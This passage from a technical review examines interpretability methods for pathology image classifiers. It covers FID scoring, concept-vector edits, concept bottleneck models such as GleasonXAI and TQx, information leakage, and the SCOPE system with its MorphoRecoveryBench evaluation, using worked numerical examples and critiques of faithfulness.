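To judge the rebuilt images, the team used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A network trained on everyday photographs turns both sets into embeddings. If μᵣ and Σᵣ are the mean and covariance of the real embeddings, and μ_g and Σ_g those of the generated ones, then

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

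A lower FID is better, and an FID of 0 means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. The team reports FIDs of 17.6 and 36.1 for its reconstructions.

These figures are hard to judge. *HistoFID* (2026) points out that FID is biased when the number of images is limited, and that the size of the bias depends on the model, so two scores can differ for reasons unrelated to image quality. *Evaluation Metric for Quality Control and Generative Models in Histopathology Images* (2024) calls FID unreliable in this field, where images are scarce and look very different from the photographs used to train the scoring network.

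FID has a more basic limitation as a measure of reconstruction because it compares sets of images rather than each patch with its own reconstruction. If a network swapped patches within the set, so that each was rebuilt as a different one, the FID would be 0 even though every reconstruction was wrong. For example, the score would not change if a healthy epidermis came back dysplastic and a dysplastic one came back healthy.

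By eye, the team found that the reconstructions kept some features much better than others and blurred dysplasia, the feature that defines the diagnosis. A plausible reason is that dysplasia consists of the size, outline and arrangement of many small nuclei, which take many numbers to describe and contribute little to the overall look of the patch. The layers of the skin are large and vary smoothly, so their position and colour can be described with only a few numbers.

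The loss also limits what the images can explain. If a decoder can't draw irregular nuclei sharply, moving a patch towards "more dysplasia" can't show a pathologist what the system has learned about them. The picture may grow darker and more crowded overall, leaving the viewer to imagine the details.

Blurring may also affect the captions if the detail is already missing from the grid of codes. The transformer could then still write "severe dysplasia" correctly by relying on something that accompanies it, such as parakeratosis in the layer above. One way to test this is to collect patches with severe dysplasia under normal keratin and check whether the captions still give the correct grade.

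### Moving images along concept vectors

Some edits added the feature they were named for along with others that tend to occur with it in diseased skin. Thomas et al. (2022) consider this a benefit because the edited image shows changes that belong together and looks like tissue that could exist.

The cause is the angle between the vectors. Let c₁ be the concept vector for inflammation and c₂ the one for dysplasia, both of length 1, and suppose their cosine similarity is 0.6. Moving a patch by 2 units along c₁ raises its inflammation score by 2, but it also unintentionally raises its dysplasia score by 2 × 0.6, or 1.2.

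Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found the same effect in photographs of celebrities. Neckties and beards both occur mostly in pictures of men, so their vectors point in similar directions, and adding a necktie to a face may add a moustache too. Their remedy is to fit all the vectors together and penalise any overlap. If C is a matrix with one concept vector in each row, the fit minimises

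L + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

where L is the usual error in separating images with a concept from images without it. The second term is zero when all the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. For the two skin concepts above it would be 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. A larger α pushes harder towards right angles, and a very large one would produce perpendicular vectors that no longer stand for anything.

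On the faces and on artificial pictures of birds, the vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular, while their ability to detect their concepts hardly changed. Faces are easier to work with than skin, though, because the face collection contains plenty of beards without neckties and anyone can see whether a moustache has appeared. If nearly all the inflamed patches in a skin collection are also dysplastic, there are few examples of inflammation alone to learn from, whatever the angle between the vectors.

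The purpose of the edit determines whether the correlated changes are useful. A scientist studying how skin typically changes before cancer develops would want to keep them, because removing them would produce a stage of disease that seldom occurs. A pathologist testing whether a classifier responds to dysplasia needs to remove them, because if an edit adds both dysplasia and inflammation, either could be responsible for a change in the prediction.

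In the interactive demonstration, Thomas treats the correlations more as a defect. Inflammation and dysplasia rise together there more closely than they do in real skin, and Thomas expects the method to become more useful as models learn to separate them. This view seems sounder, because a realistic correlation may be informative but an exaggerated one misleads the viewer about the disease, and the edited images alone don't show which kind it is.

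Thomas also hopes that concept vectors could place a cancer on a continuous scale and so reduce disagreement between pathologists. A computed score would be repeatable, but a linear classifier learns only to separate patches with a given label from patches without it. A patch far from the boundary doesn't necessarily have more severe disease than one close to it. Someone would have to compare the scores with grades from several pathologists before using the scores as a scale.

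Large edits are also a problem because increasing λ far enough will eventually produce an image unlike any real tissue. The demonstration partly guards against this by plotting real and generated patches on a two-dimensional map, so that a user can see which generated patches fall outside the cloud of real ones. Those patches shouldn't count as evidence about skin.

### Caption, edit and caption again

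The captions and concept vectors could be used to check each other. A user would caption a patch, move its encoding along the dysplasia vector, decode the result and caption the new image. If the caption changed from "mild dysplasia" to "severe dysplasia" and its other two sentences stayed the same, the captions and the vector would represent dysplasia consistently. The team proposed this check but did not measure how often it works.

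To measure this, a team could raise dysplasia in 100 patches whose captions say "mild" and count how many of the new captions give a higher grade. Suppose 70 do. Blurring alone could cause some of those changes, so the team would need to pass the same 100 patches through the autoencoder with λ set to zero and caption the results. If 25 of these unedited copies also received a higher grade, the edit itself would account for far fewer than 70. The team would also have to count how often the sentences on keratin and the dermis changed when they should not have.

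An unchanged caption would be harder to interpret, because the transformer may give no weight to dysplasia or the decoder may have failed to show it in the image. For tissue images, *CPathOGen* (2026) addresses this problem by using a generated image to probe a model only if the requested change can be recovered from that image.

There is also some reason to doubt the captions of generated images. Thomas warns that the examples in the demonstration, where a transformer captions images from across the embedding space, "still contain many errors". That model is not identical to the one that scored 92%, but the loop depends on captioning generated images, and a high score on real patches doesn't guarantee that their captions will be accurate.

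Without the loop, the captions and the concept vectors are only weakly connected. The transformer generates captions from the grid of codes, while the concept vectors belong to the separate autoencoder's 512 numbers, which the transformer never receives. Even a perfect concept vector for dysplasia would show only that those numbers encode dysplasia. It would give no evidence about why the transformer wrote "severe". The connection is weaker than in TCAV, where the vector at least belongs to a layer of the network being examined.

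The authors consider the method better suited to interpretation than to writing clinical reports. Their caution about reports is easy to accept, since about one finding word in five may be wrong. For interpretation, the sliders and captions let a user explore how these particular networks represent skin. Thomas sees the captions as a way for people to criticise a model's knowledge, and they do serve this purpose. If a caption calls a healthy epidermis dysplastic, a reader can spot an error that would be hidden in a row of 512 numbers.

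The experiment had no independent diagnostic classifier, so there was no diagnosis for the text or edited images to explain. A hospital with such a classifier could run it on the edited patches to see whether its output changes, much as *SCALE* (2026) runs altered tissue back through the slide classifier that made the original prediction.

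## Classifiers that decide from words

A concept bottleneck adds what the skin cancer experiment lacked, a diagnosis, and computes it from the named concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, set out the modern form of the design. One network, g, converts an image x into a score for each concept on a fixed list. Another, f, computes the prediction from those scores alone:

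ŷ = f(g(x))

The team tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays, which the model graded for osteoarthritis using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, they can correct its score and the model recomputes the grade.

### Changing one concept score

Suppose a hospital has a concept bottleneck model that recognises high-grade tumours from three concept scores. The model multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 2.5. A pathologist notices that the cells the model classified as dividing are actually dying, and lowers the mitosis score from 0.8 to 0.1. All the numbers are invented.

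| Concept | Weight | Original score | Contribution | Corrected score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged nuclei | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 0.9 | 1.80 |
| Frequent mitoses | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Necrosis | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The original total is 3.25 − 2.5 = 0.75, which the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) converts to a 68% probability of high grade. After the correction, the total is 2.20 − 2.5 = −0.30 and the probability is 43%, so the high-grade diagnosis depended on the mitosis score.

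Changing a caption, such as one of MDNet's reports, does not change the label. Koh and colleagues point out that changing a concept also has no effect on the label in any network that predicts the two side by side. They note that some networks pass both the concept scores and the image to the final step. Correcting a score can change these networks' predictions, but the image can still affect the prediction directly, through what they call a side channel.

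The pathologist's correction shows what follows from a mitosis score of 0.8, but not what in the image produced that score.

### Grading prostate cancer from named patterns

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the architecture of its glands. Under the Gleason system, they assign areas of tumour to patterns 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the least gland-like. *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025) describes GleasonXAI, a network trained on 1,015 tissue cores, which are small round samples. An international group of 54 pathologists contributed to the annotations and terminology. Each core was marked by three of them with explanations from a fixed list, such as "poorly formed glands" for pattern 4.

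For every pixel, the network predicts a probability for each of nine explanations and for benign tissue. The probability of each Gleason pattern is the sum of the probabilities of its explanations. The image affects the grade only through these predicted probabilities, and the sum uses no learned weights.

The team measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and annotated areas, divided by the sum of those areas. Averaged over three training runs, GleasonXAI scored 0.713 on Gleason patterns, compared with 0.691 for a network trained to predict the patterns directly. The team reasonably describes GleasonXAI's performance as comparable or better.

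The explanation shown for a pixel can still disagree with its grade. For example, a pixel might have probabilities of 0.4 for poorly formed glands, 0.3 for solid groups of tumour cells, 0.2 for comedonecrosis (dead tissue in the middle of a tumour nest) and 0.1 for benign tissue. Solid groups and comedonecrosis both belong to pattern 5, so the pixel is graded as pattern 5, with a total of 0.5 against 0.4 for pattern 4. But a map of the most likely explanation would show poorly formed glands, which belong to pattern 4.

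A more serious problem is that each explanation already implies a grade. The network could recognise pattern 5 by an unnamed cue and then divide the probability among the usual pattern 5 explanations. The annotation procedure may encourage this, because the pathologists chose explanations for areas of each core that were already outlined and graded, although they could disagree with the grade.

The results are consistent with this possibility but don't prove it. GleasonXAI seldom confused explanations from different patterns, but excluding the rarest explanations, its accuracy on individual ones ranged from 44% for poorly formed glands to 74% for individual glands. It never gave comedonecrosis as the most likely explanation, although pathologists need to look for this feature when they assess a patient's risk. It could therefore grade an area with comedonecrosis correctly but give an explanation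 that omits the necrosis.

### Replacing an image with pathology terms

In *Towards a text-based quantitative and explainable histopathology image analysis*, Nguyen, Vuong and Kwak describe TQx, a 2024 system that uses an existing vision-language model and needs no concept labels from doctors. They collected 28,292 pathology terms and also made narrower pools, including one of 2,215 names for abnormal growths. From each pool they kept the 1,000 terms that best matched the images in a dataset.

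If sⱼ is a patch's similarity to term j and fⱼ is the embedding of that term, TQx represents the patch as

t = α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + … + α₁₀₀₀f₁₀₀₀, where αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

A small network then classifies the patch from t. The team compared this with classifying the ordinary image embedding, averaging accuracy over 50 training runs:

| Task | Image embedding | Terms from full pool | Names of abnormal growths |
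|---|---|---|---|
| Grading colon cancer | 81.7% | 77.0% | 79.6% |
| Detecting lung tumours | 83.9% | 87.3% | 89.3% |
| Staging breast cancer | 75.1% | 72.7% | 73.1% |
| Grading bladder cancer | 86.1% | 85.2% | 78.2% |

The image affects the decision only through its similarity to the terms, so TQx is formally a bottleneck, but it can still pass on a lot of information about the image. In an embedding of two numbers, the cosine similarities to two terms that point in different directions determine the image's direction exactly. A thousand terms can do the same for an embedding of several hundred numbers, and the weighted average t can preserve that information. An ink mark could slightly shift all 1,000 similarities, and the classifier could learn to detect the shift even if no term describes ink.

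To interpret the results, Nguyen and colleagues list the five best-matching terms for each cluster of similar images, rather than the thousand weights. Some terms name the wrong organ, such as "Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma" for breast tissue. Normal tissue often matched the names of benign tumours, probably because the available terms name only abnormal growths. The classifier can still be accurate, because even a wrong term is useful if it consistently matches one class.

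### Written criteria, with the image still present

RECAP-PATH uses full descriptions instead of scores. As Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive diagnostic reasoning framework for pathology with multimodal large language models*, explain, a multimodal model M first writes a description d of image x, following instructions q. It then answers a diagnostic question p:

d = M(x, q)

ŷ = M(x, p, d)

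The system learns by rewriting the instructions q, without changing the model's weights. In each round, M reviews cases it got wrong and proposes new instructions. An early phase favours instructions with more varied pathology terms, and a later phase favours those that give the most accurate diagnoses on labelled images. With 30 training images per class of breast tissue, the instructions grew from a general request into criteria covering invasion, tissue architecture, nuclei, mitoses and the surrounding connective tissue.

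With Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model released in early 2025, changing the instructions for writing the description raised accuracy from 71.9% to 91.3% in separating normal tissue from invasive cancer, so the description evidently affects the diagnosis. Accuracy with clinical definitions written by hand was 86.0%.

However, x appears in both formulas, so the model also receives the image when it makes the final decision. For any one image, it may have relied on the description, the image or both. If x were withheld from the final step, the drop in accuracy would show how much the system had depended on seeing the image directly. Even then, d might contain the diagnosis, since the model is instructed to give the diagnostic significance of each feature, and the final step could copy it. Experiments that edit a model's written reasoning test more directly whether its decision depends on that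 reasoning. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may contain invented features, and recommend using them for expert checking and error analysis, not as an infallible view of how the model decides.

### A diagnosis that selects its own features

*PathKGen* (Rajapaksha, Herath and colleagues, 2026) chooses a cancer type before generating any text. A classifier uses a slide's embedding and the organ the tissue came from to choose one of 31 types. The system then looks up that type in a knowledge graph, a set of linked medical terms, and retrieves its typical features. A language model receives these features along with the image embeddings and writes a report that ends in a diagnosis.

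The classifier chooses the cancer type before the system retrieves any features, and all slides assigned to that type get the same features. The retrieved graph is therefore close to what Hendricks and colleagues called a definition, although the team presents it as the system's diagnostic reasoning. Details of the particular slide can enter the report only through the image embeddings, which the language model is meant to use to confirm or reject the typical features.

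To test how much the retrieved features matter, the team gave the finished system a random wrong cancer type. They scored the reports on WSI-Precision, a metric in which a language model checks the text against claims from the reference report. The score fell from 0.480 to 0.254. It was 0.483 with the correct type for every slide, and 0.466 for a version trained without the knowledge graph. Correct features therefore helped only slightly, but wrong ones cut the score by nearly half even though the model still had the image. Rajapaksha and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the model uses the knowledge it receives, but it is also evidence that the findings in the report follow the cancer type the model is given.

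The classifier chose the right type for 97.5% of test slides, so such errors should be rare on similar data. But its data came from WSI-Bench, where most test patients also appear in the training set. At a new hospital, wrong types and the convincing features that come with them could be more common.

### Leakage through concept scores

Even without a side channel, a concept score can carry information that its name does not suggest. Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the diagnosis as

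I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true label for a concept, Ĉ is the model's representation of it, and Y is the diagnosis. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A mitosis score leaks if it contains more information about the diagnosis than the true presence or absence of mitoses does.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes an extreme case in which a model had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only two concepts, "4" and "5", on data containing neither digit. The correct label for both concepts was always "no", so the labels could not help to predict whether a digit was odd or even. The continuous scores for the two concepts still helped, because different digits resemble a 4 or a 5 to different degrees.

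The three-concept tumour classifier shows how ink might leak this way. After the pathologist's correction, the necrosis score was 0.1 and the probability of high grade was 43%. Suppose an ink mark raises the necrosis score to 0.4. The total rises by 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75, from −0.30 to 0.45, and the probability rises to 61%. If the written report treats necrosis as absent whenever its score is below 0.5, it will read "no necrosis" with or without the ink, even though the ink has changed the diagnosis.

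Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the calculation would stop this. Only enlarged nuclei would then count, giving a total of 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and a probability of 38% in both cases. The ink would have to push the necrosis score above 0.5 to have any effect, and the report would then list necrosis that a pathologist could see was missing. However, *Promises and Pitfalls* warns that leakage may remain a problem with any form of score, including rounded ones.

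The training method can also affect leakage. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the scores that g produces, so it can exploit small differences between them. Joint training also adjusts g to improve the diagnosis, so g may encode extra useful information in the scores. Koh and colleagues tried all three methods on photographs of 200 bird species. The error was about 24% with independent and sequential training, 19.9% with joint training and 17.5% for an ordinary network. Some of the gain from joint training may come from leakage.

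*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that accuracy doesn't reveal leakage, because leakage may not hurt performance and often improves it. Accurate concept scores also don't guarantee that the scores reflect what is in the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) traced concept scores back to the image and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there.

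*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a more direct test. The researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels contain no information about the image or its class, and retrain the model. If it still predicts the class well, class information must be reaching the prediction in some other way. A "label-free" bottleneck, which uses no human concept labels, leaked this information strongly through its continuous scores. TQx also relies on continuous scores without human labels, so it should be tested the same way.

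A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes a score that averages the excess information over all concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied such a score to several designs and reports almost no leakage for one called ECBM, which scored 0.0017 compared with 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck. ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so there is little need for the concepts to carry extra information.

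Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having. Concept lists are usually incomplete, and a strict bottleneck loses accuracy when it lacks an important concept, such as "scales" for recognising reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model to predict well even when a user sets every concept to its true value. The leaked information can then make up for missing concepts without making users' corrections useless.

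This argument is good if the aim is an accurate model that doctors can correct, but weaker if the aim is to explain a diagnosis, because the extra information might be ink. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a concern but treats them as a general problem of neural networks. The paper also argues that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That claim seems too strong for the last step of the calculation. If f receives only yes-or-no scores and its weights are visible, the scores fully explain the prediction, even when it is poor.

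### A correct diagnosis from a wrong finding

*ConceptM3oE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) classifies childhood brain tumours from concepts such as necrosis and mitotic activity. Each concept has a readable score, but the classifier also receives a longer list of numbers for it, including features taken directly from the image. The team added these features to preserve information that the concepts miss.

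For one high-grade tumour, the researchers compared the six concepts that contributed most with the reasons given by an independent neuropathologist. Five matched, but the model gave the sixth, mitotic activity, a probability of 0.019, although the pathology report recorded six mitoses in ten high-power microscope fields. The diagnosis was still correct, so checking it alone would have given no reason to question the mitosis score, and a reader who saw five sensible findings might well have accepted the sixth.

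The model combines the outputs of four sub-networks, called experts. Two of them, one using slide patches and the other a map of how the cells are arranged, did about as well as chance or worse at scoring cellularity and mitotic activity. Yet the cell-map expert had the largest average weight for high-grade tumours, at 0.562. Much of the evidence for those diagnoses therefore came from an expert whose scores for these two concepts, which are among the most important, had little to do with the features they were named after.

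### The cost in annotation and accuracy

Labeling concepts takes far more work than labeling diagnoses. For GleasonXAI, annotation ran from March to October 2023, and the team dropped 165 cores because too few pathologists finished annotating them. The pathologists also disagreed more as the descriptions became more detailed. At least two of the three agreed on the Gleason pattern for 97.5% of tissue pixels, on the explanation for 86.4%, and on the most detailed description for 67.8%.

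Mittmann and colleagues accounted for disagreement among pathologists by training on the proportion who chose each explanation. When they trained otherwise comparable networks on majority votes instead, the average Dice score over the Gleason patterns fell from 0.625 to 0.168. Recording this disagreement requires more than one annotator per image.

Other sources of concepts take less work. Wang and colleagues had a language model extract them from pathology reports, and *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) builds interpretable classifiers on concepts mined from about a million image captions. For the bird photographs, Koh and colleagues gave all members of a species the same concept labels. This removes noise, but it also lets a network infer the concepts from the species, when a bottleneck is meant to make it predict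 the species from the concepts.

The loss in accuracy varies. On the knee X-rays, the jointly trained bottleneck had a typical error of 0.418 grades, slightly better than the ordinary network's 0.441. RECAP-PATH came within about a percentage point of a linear classifier trained on image embeddings, which reached 92.5%. For the brain tumours, the best concept model had an F1 of 0.773, averaged over four tumour types, compared with 0.799 for the best model without concepts.

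Two of these results depend partly on image information that reaches the classifier without passing through the words. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of their model that gave the classifier only a single score for each concept. With biomarkers as the concepts, F1 was 0.415, compared with 0.749 when the classifier had the longer lists of numbers. The gap might narrow with more than the 199 slides the team had, but much of the model's accuracy clearly came from information outside the readable scores.

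GleasonXAI is the best evidence that a strict design can avoid this loss, but its task is unusually suitable because pathologists define Gleason patterns by the features on its list. Survival and drug response are not defined by tissue features, so nobody can be sure in advance which concepts a classifier would need to predict them.

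## Describing a finished slide classifier in words

When nobody knows in advance which tissue features matter, a hospital can train an ordinary slide classifier first, then calculate which terms from a long, general vocabulary best account for its scores. Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues describe one such system, SCOPE, released in September 2026, in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*. SCOPE produces a short text about a whole class of slides, such as those from tumours with a particular mutation, instead of one patient. The team built it to suggest links between tissue and disease that researchers could then check.

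### A vocabulary of 989 terms

SCOPE's vocabulary comes from Quilt-1M, a collection of about a million captioned tissue images taken from educational videos in which pathologists describe what they see. Lazard and colleagues extracted noun phrases from the captions and merged those with nearly the same meaning. A language model removed diagnoses, such as "carcinoma", and anything else that doesn't describe the form of the tissue, but kept terms such as "signet ring cell". The 989 most frequent remaining terms became the concept bank.

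Without that filter, SCOPE could explain that a classifier detects carcinoma because the slides show carcinoma. But the filter probably also removes "pen mark" and "out of focus". At least one by-product of slide preparation was not removed, since a published text mentions "retraction artifact", a gap that opens around groups of cells when the tissue shrinks.

### From a slide embedding to about 25 terms

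SCOPE works only if the classifier's patch embeddings come from a vision-language model, because the terms and patches must be embedded in the same space. The team used a model called PathGen-CLIP-L, whose embeddings have 768 numbers. A hospital whose classifier uses an image-only encoder would have to train a new classifier before using SCOPE.

Attention pooling makes the slide embedding z a weighted average of patch embeddings, so it lies in the same space as they do. SCOPE looks for a few terms whose embeddings add up to something close to z. Let C be a matrix with one term's embedding in each column, and let uₖ be the amount of term k. The calculation finds the amounts that minimise

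‖Cu − z̃‖² + 2λ(u₁ + u₂ + … + u₉₈₉), with every uₖ ≥ 0

Here z̃ is the slide embedding after centring and rescaling to length 1. The team does the same to the term embeddings, because images and texts otherwise occupy separate regions of the shared space. The squared part of the formula penalises a poor reconstruction. The part with λ penalises the total size of the uₖ, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer terms, and the default setting keeps about 25 per slide.

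Decomposing the pooled embedding takes about 5.5 milliseconds. Decomposing every patch of an average slide separately would take 66.5 seconds on the same processor.

### Each term's share of the score

The classifier's last layer is linear. Before conversion to a probability, its score for a class is the log-odds

ℓ = w · z + b

Any slide embedding can be written as the reconstruction plus whatever the reconstruction misses:

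z = u₁c₁ + u₂c₂ + … + u₉₈₉c₉₈₉ + r, where r = z − Cu

Substituting this into the score gives

ℓ = u₁(c₁ · w) + u₂(c₂ · w) + … + u₉₈₉(c₉₈₉ · w) + r · w + b

The contribution of term k is uₖ(cₖ · w), the amount of the term in the slide multiplied by the slope of the score along that term's direction. TCAV uses the same kind of slope but keeps only its sign, whereas SCOPE also keeps its size. Since the amounts can't be negative and the slopes are fixed, each term pushes the score the same way on every slide. The residual, r · w, is the part of the score that no term accounts for.

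In an invented example, the embedding has four numbers. The terms "necrosis", "crowded nuclei" and "gland formation" point along the first three. The fourth number rises with ink, and the bank has no term for ink. A slide has z = (0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6), and the classifier has w = (1.2, 0.5, −1.0, 3.0) and b = −1. If we leave out the centring and rescaling, a λ of 0.1 lowers the amount of each term by 0.1.

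| Part of the score | Amount | Slope | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necrosis | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| Crowded nuclei | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Gland formation | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 |
| Residual | | | 1.87 |
| Constant b | | | −1.00 |
| Total | | | 1.40 |

The total equals the score the classifier computes directly from z, and it corresponds to a probability of 80%. Ink accounts for 1.80 of the residual, and the lowered amounts account for the other 0.07. Without the residual, the score would be −0.47 and the probability 38%. With λ at 0.2, gland formation would drop out of the list.

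The team averages each term's contribution over all the slides in the dataset and lists the terms that raise the score separately from those that lower it. The language model GPT-5.2 receives each list with its numbers and writes one to three sentences, giving more prominence to larger contributions. It doesn't receive the name of the class, which would have let it repeat a textbook description. It also doesn't receive the residual, so if the invented slide were typical of its class, GPT-5.2 would write about necrosis and crowded nuclei but omit the ink behind most of the score.

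### MorphoRecoveryBench

To test the texts, Lazard and colleagues assembled MorphoRecoveryBench, a set of seven two-way classification tasks on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas. Five involve distinguishing tumour types, such as two kinds of lung cancer, and two involve molecular properties of breast and bowel cancer. For each of the eleven classes with a well-documented appearance, the team gathered features from the literature, and a pathologist condensed them into a reference description of one to three sentences.

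GPT-5.2 also judges each generated text by splitting it into claims and comparing them with the reference. Precision is the share of claims that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's features that the text includes. For example, the reference for squamous cell lung cancer lists keratinisation, squamous pearls (whorls of keratin) and bridges between cells. One SCOPE text included two of the three, so its recall was 0.67. It also mentioned necrosis, frequent cell division and several other features, so its precision was only 0.30 and its F1 was 0.41. The tumours may well have had those extra features, but the reference doesn't list them.

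The team compared SCOPE with methods that score every patch for all 989 terms and train a classifier on those scores. These are the F1 scores averaged over the 11 classes:

| How the terms are chosen | F1 |
|---|---|
| SCOPE, sparse decomposition of the slide embedding | 0.50 |
| Sparse decomposition of each patch | 0.47 |
| The 25 most similar terms for each patch | 0.31 |
| Similarity to all terms for each patch | 0.11 |
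| Random terms | 0.09 |

The difference between the two sparse methods could easily be due to chance, and so could the difference between plain similarity and random terms. Yet the classifier trained on plain similarities had an average AUROC of 0.88, so it separated the classes quite well even though the names of its scores explained almost nothing. Similarly, TQx could classify tissue using the names of diseases from the wrong organ.

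In a further experiment on kidney tissue, similarity gave high scores to wrong terms as well as right ones. Patches with clear cytoplasm scored high for "clear cytoplasm", but also for "corps ronds", a type of abnormal skin cell. Across 200 concepts, an average of 83 terms in the bank could pick out a given concept's images with an AUROC of at least 0.65. Sparse decomposition cut that number to 1.9 by making the terms compete to explain the same embedding. However, the AUROC for the correct term also fell, from 0.73 to 0.58, which is not far above chance. A sparse list for a single patch will therefore often omit a feature that is plainly there. SCOPE's average over hundreds of slides should be more dependable than its list for a single slide.

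### How far to trust the scores

A pathologist scored 47 of the generated texts by the same rules as GPT-5.2, and their F1 scores had a correlation of 0.87. That supports using GPT-5.2 to rank methods. But 36 of the 47 texts came from the patch-level methods, and many of those texts were very poor. Such a wide spread in quality makes a high correlation easier to reach. On SCOPE's 11 texts the pathologist was stricter, with an average F1 of 0.44 against 0.52 from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was instructed to be generous, so it may, for instance, accept "nuclear enlargement" as a match for "nuclear pleomorphism", although nuclei can all be large without varying much.

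The language model also adds noise. When the team repeated the writing and judging 20 times from identical lists of terms, F1 for a typical class had a standard deviation of 0.09. A difference of a few points between two texts on one class is therefore weak evidence that one text is better.

The choice of vision-language model matters much more. The average F1 was 0.50 with PathGen-CLIP-L, 0.27 with MUSK and 0.22 with CONCH, although the classifiers built on all three had AUROCs above 0.86. Each classifier learned from a different set of embeddings, so the three may use different features, but it seems more likely that MUSK and CONCH match images to descriptive terms less precisely. Lazard and colleagues suspect that PathGen-CLIP-L benefited from training captions that describe tissue in more detail, while the other models' captions focus more on diagnoses. Either way, someone who picks an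 encoder for its classification accuracy could get a much worse explanation without noticing.

The vocabulary is another limit. A bank of 3,346 terms did no better than the bank of 989, but adding terms from the references that the bank lacked raised F1 by five points on average. For hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer, adding seven missing terms raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.72. A researcher looking for an unknown feature has no reference to show which terms are missing.

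### The wrong organ and the wrong virus

The most common error a pathologist found in SCOPE's texts was confabulation, usually of a feature that doesn't belong in the organ. For example, the text for clear-cell kidney cancer correctly describes clear cells and fine blood vessels, but also mentions mild acanthosis, a thickening of the skin's outer layer.

The team also applied SCOPE to 26 molecular tasks beyond the benchmark. One was to predict whether a head and neck cancer is positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), and the classifier achieved an AUROC of 0.835. The text for HPV-positive tumours describes nests of small blue cells with neatly aligned edges, "consistent with a basal cell carcinoma–type pattern". Basal cell carcinoma is a skin cancer, but much of the description is still sound, because HPV-positive tumours often do consist of such basaloid cells and attract many lymphocytes.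 The concept bank was meant to contain no diagnoses, so GPT-5.2 probably inferred this one from the combination of terms. A reader who saw only the text might conclude that the classifier had learned to recognise the wrong disease.

The text for HPV-negative tumours contains a stranger mistake. It correctly describes keratinising squamous cells but then lists koilocytic change as a notable feature, even though koilocytes are cells altered by HPV. Perhaps the term's embedding lies close to those of other changes in squamous cells, or perhaps the classifier learned something odd about these slides, but we can't tell which from the text.

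### What MorphoRecoveryBench rewards

MorphoRecoveryBench measures whether a text agrees with textbook descriptions of a disease. A faithful account of a classifier will therefore score badly if the classifier has learned something other than the textbook features.

Suppose one hospital supplied all the squamous lung cancers in a dataset and marked them with blue ink, and the classifier learned to detect the ink. The accurate explanation, "blue ink at the edge of the tumour", matches nothing in the reference and would have an F1 of 0. A text about keratinisation, squamous pearls and intercellular bridges would have an F1 of 1, even though the classifier uses none of them. The score therefore measures plausibility, and is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the classifier uses the textbook features.

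That assumption is fairly reasonable for some of the tasks. Pathologists define the two lung cancers by their appearance, and a classifier with an AUROC of 0.97 almost certainly detects the visible differences between them. The assumption is much weaker for a mutation that nobody has linked to any visible feature, which is where the team most wants to use SCOPE. Lazard and colleagues accept that rediscovering known features is only a proxy for discovering new ones, and they call the texts for the 26 further tasks unvalidated hypotheses.

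The random-term baseline shows that SCOPE's terms are far better than chance. A stronger baseline would be a text that GPT-5.2 writes from the class name alone, the kind that Hendricks and colleagues called a definition. It would probably beat SCOPE, since the references come from standard literature, and it would show that a text can score high without using any information from the classifier. To measure faithfulness, the team could train classifiers on slides with a known shortcut, as Sauter and colleagues did with red squares, and count how often SCOPE's text mentions the shortcut.

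### What the additive formula guarantees

The contributions, the residual and the constant always add up to the classifier's score. This is an advantage over a caption or a heatmap, because a reader can check the sum and see how much each term adds to it. But the residual is defined as whatever is left over, so the total would match the score even if the contributions were random. A correct sum is therefore not evidence that the terms describe the tissue.

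The size of the residual therefore matters. The team tested a concept bottleneck version of SCOPE, which drops the residual and classifies from the terms alone. Its average AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.95 for the full classifier and 0.96 for an ordinary classifier built on Virchow2, a strong image-only encoder. On average, the terms therefore contain most of the information needed to separate the classes.

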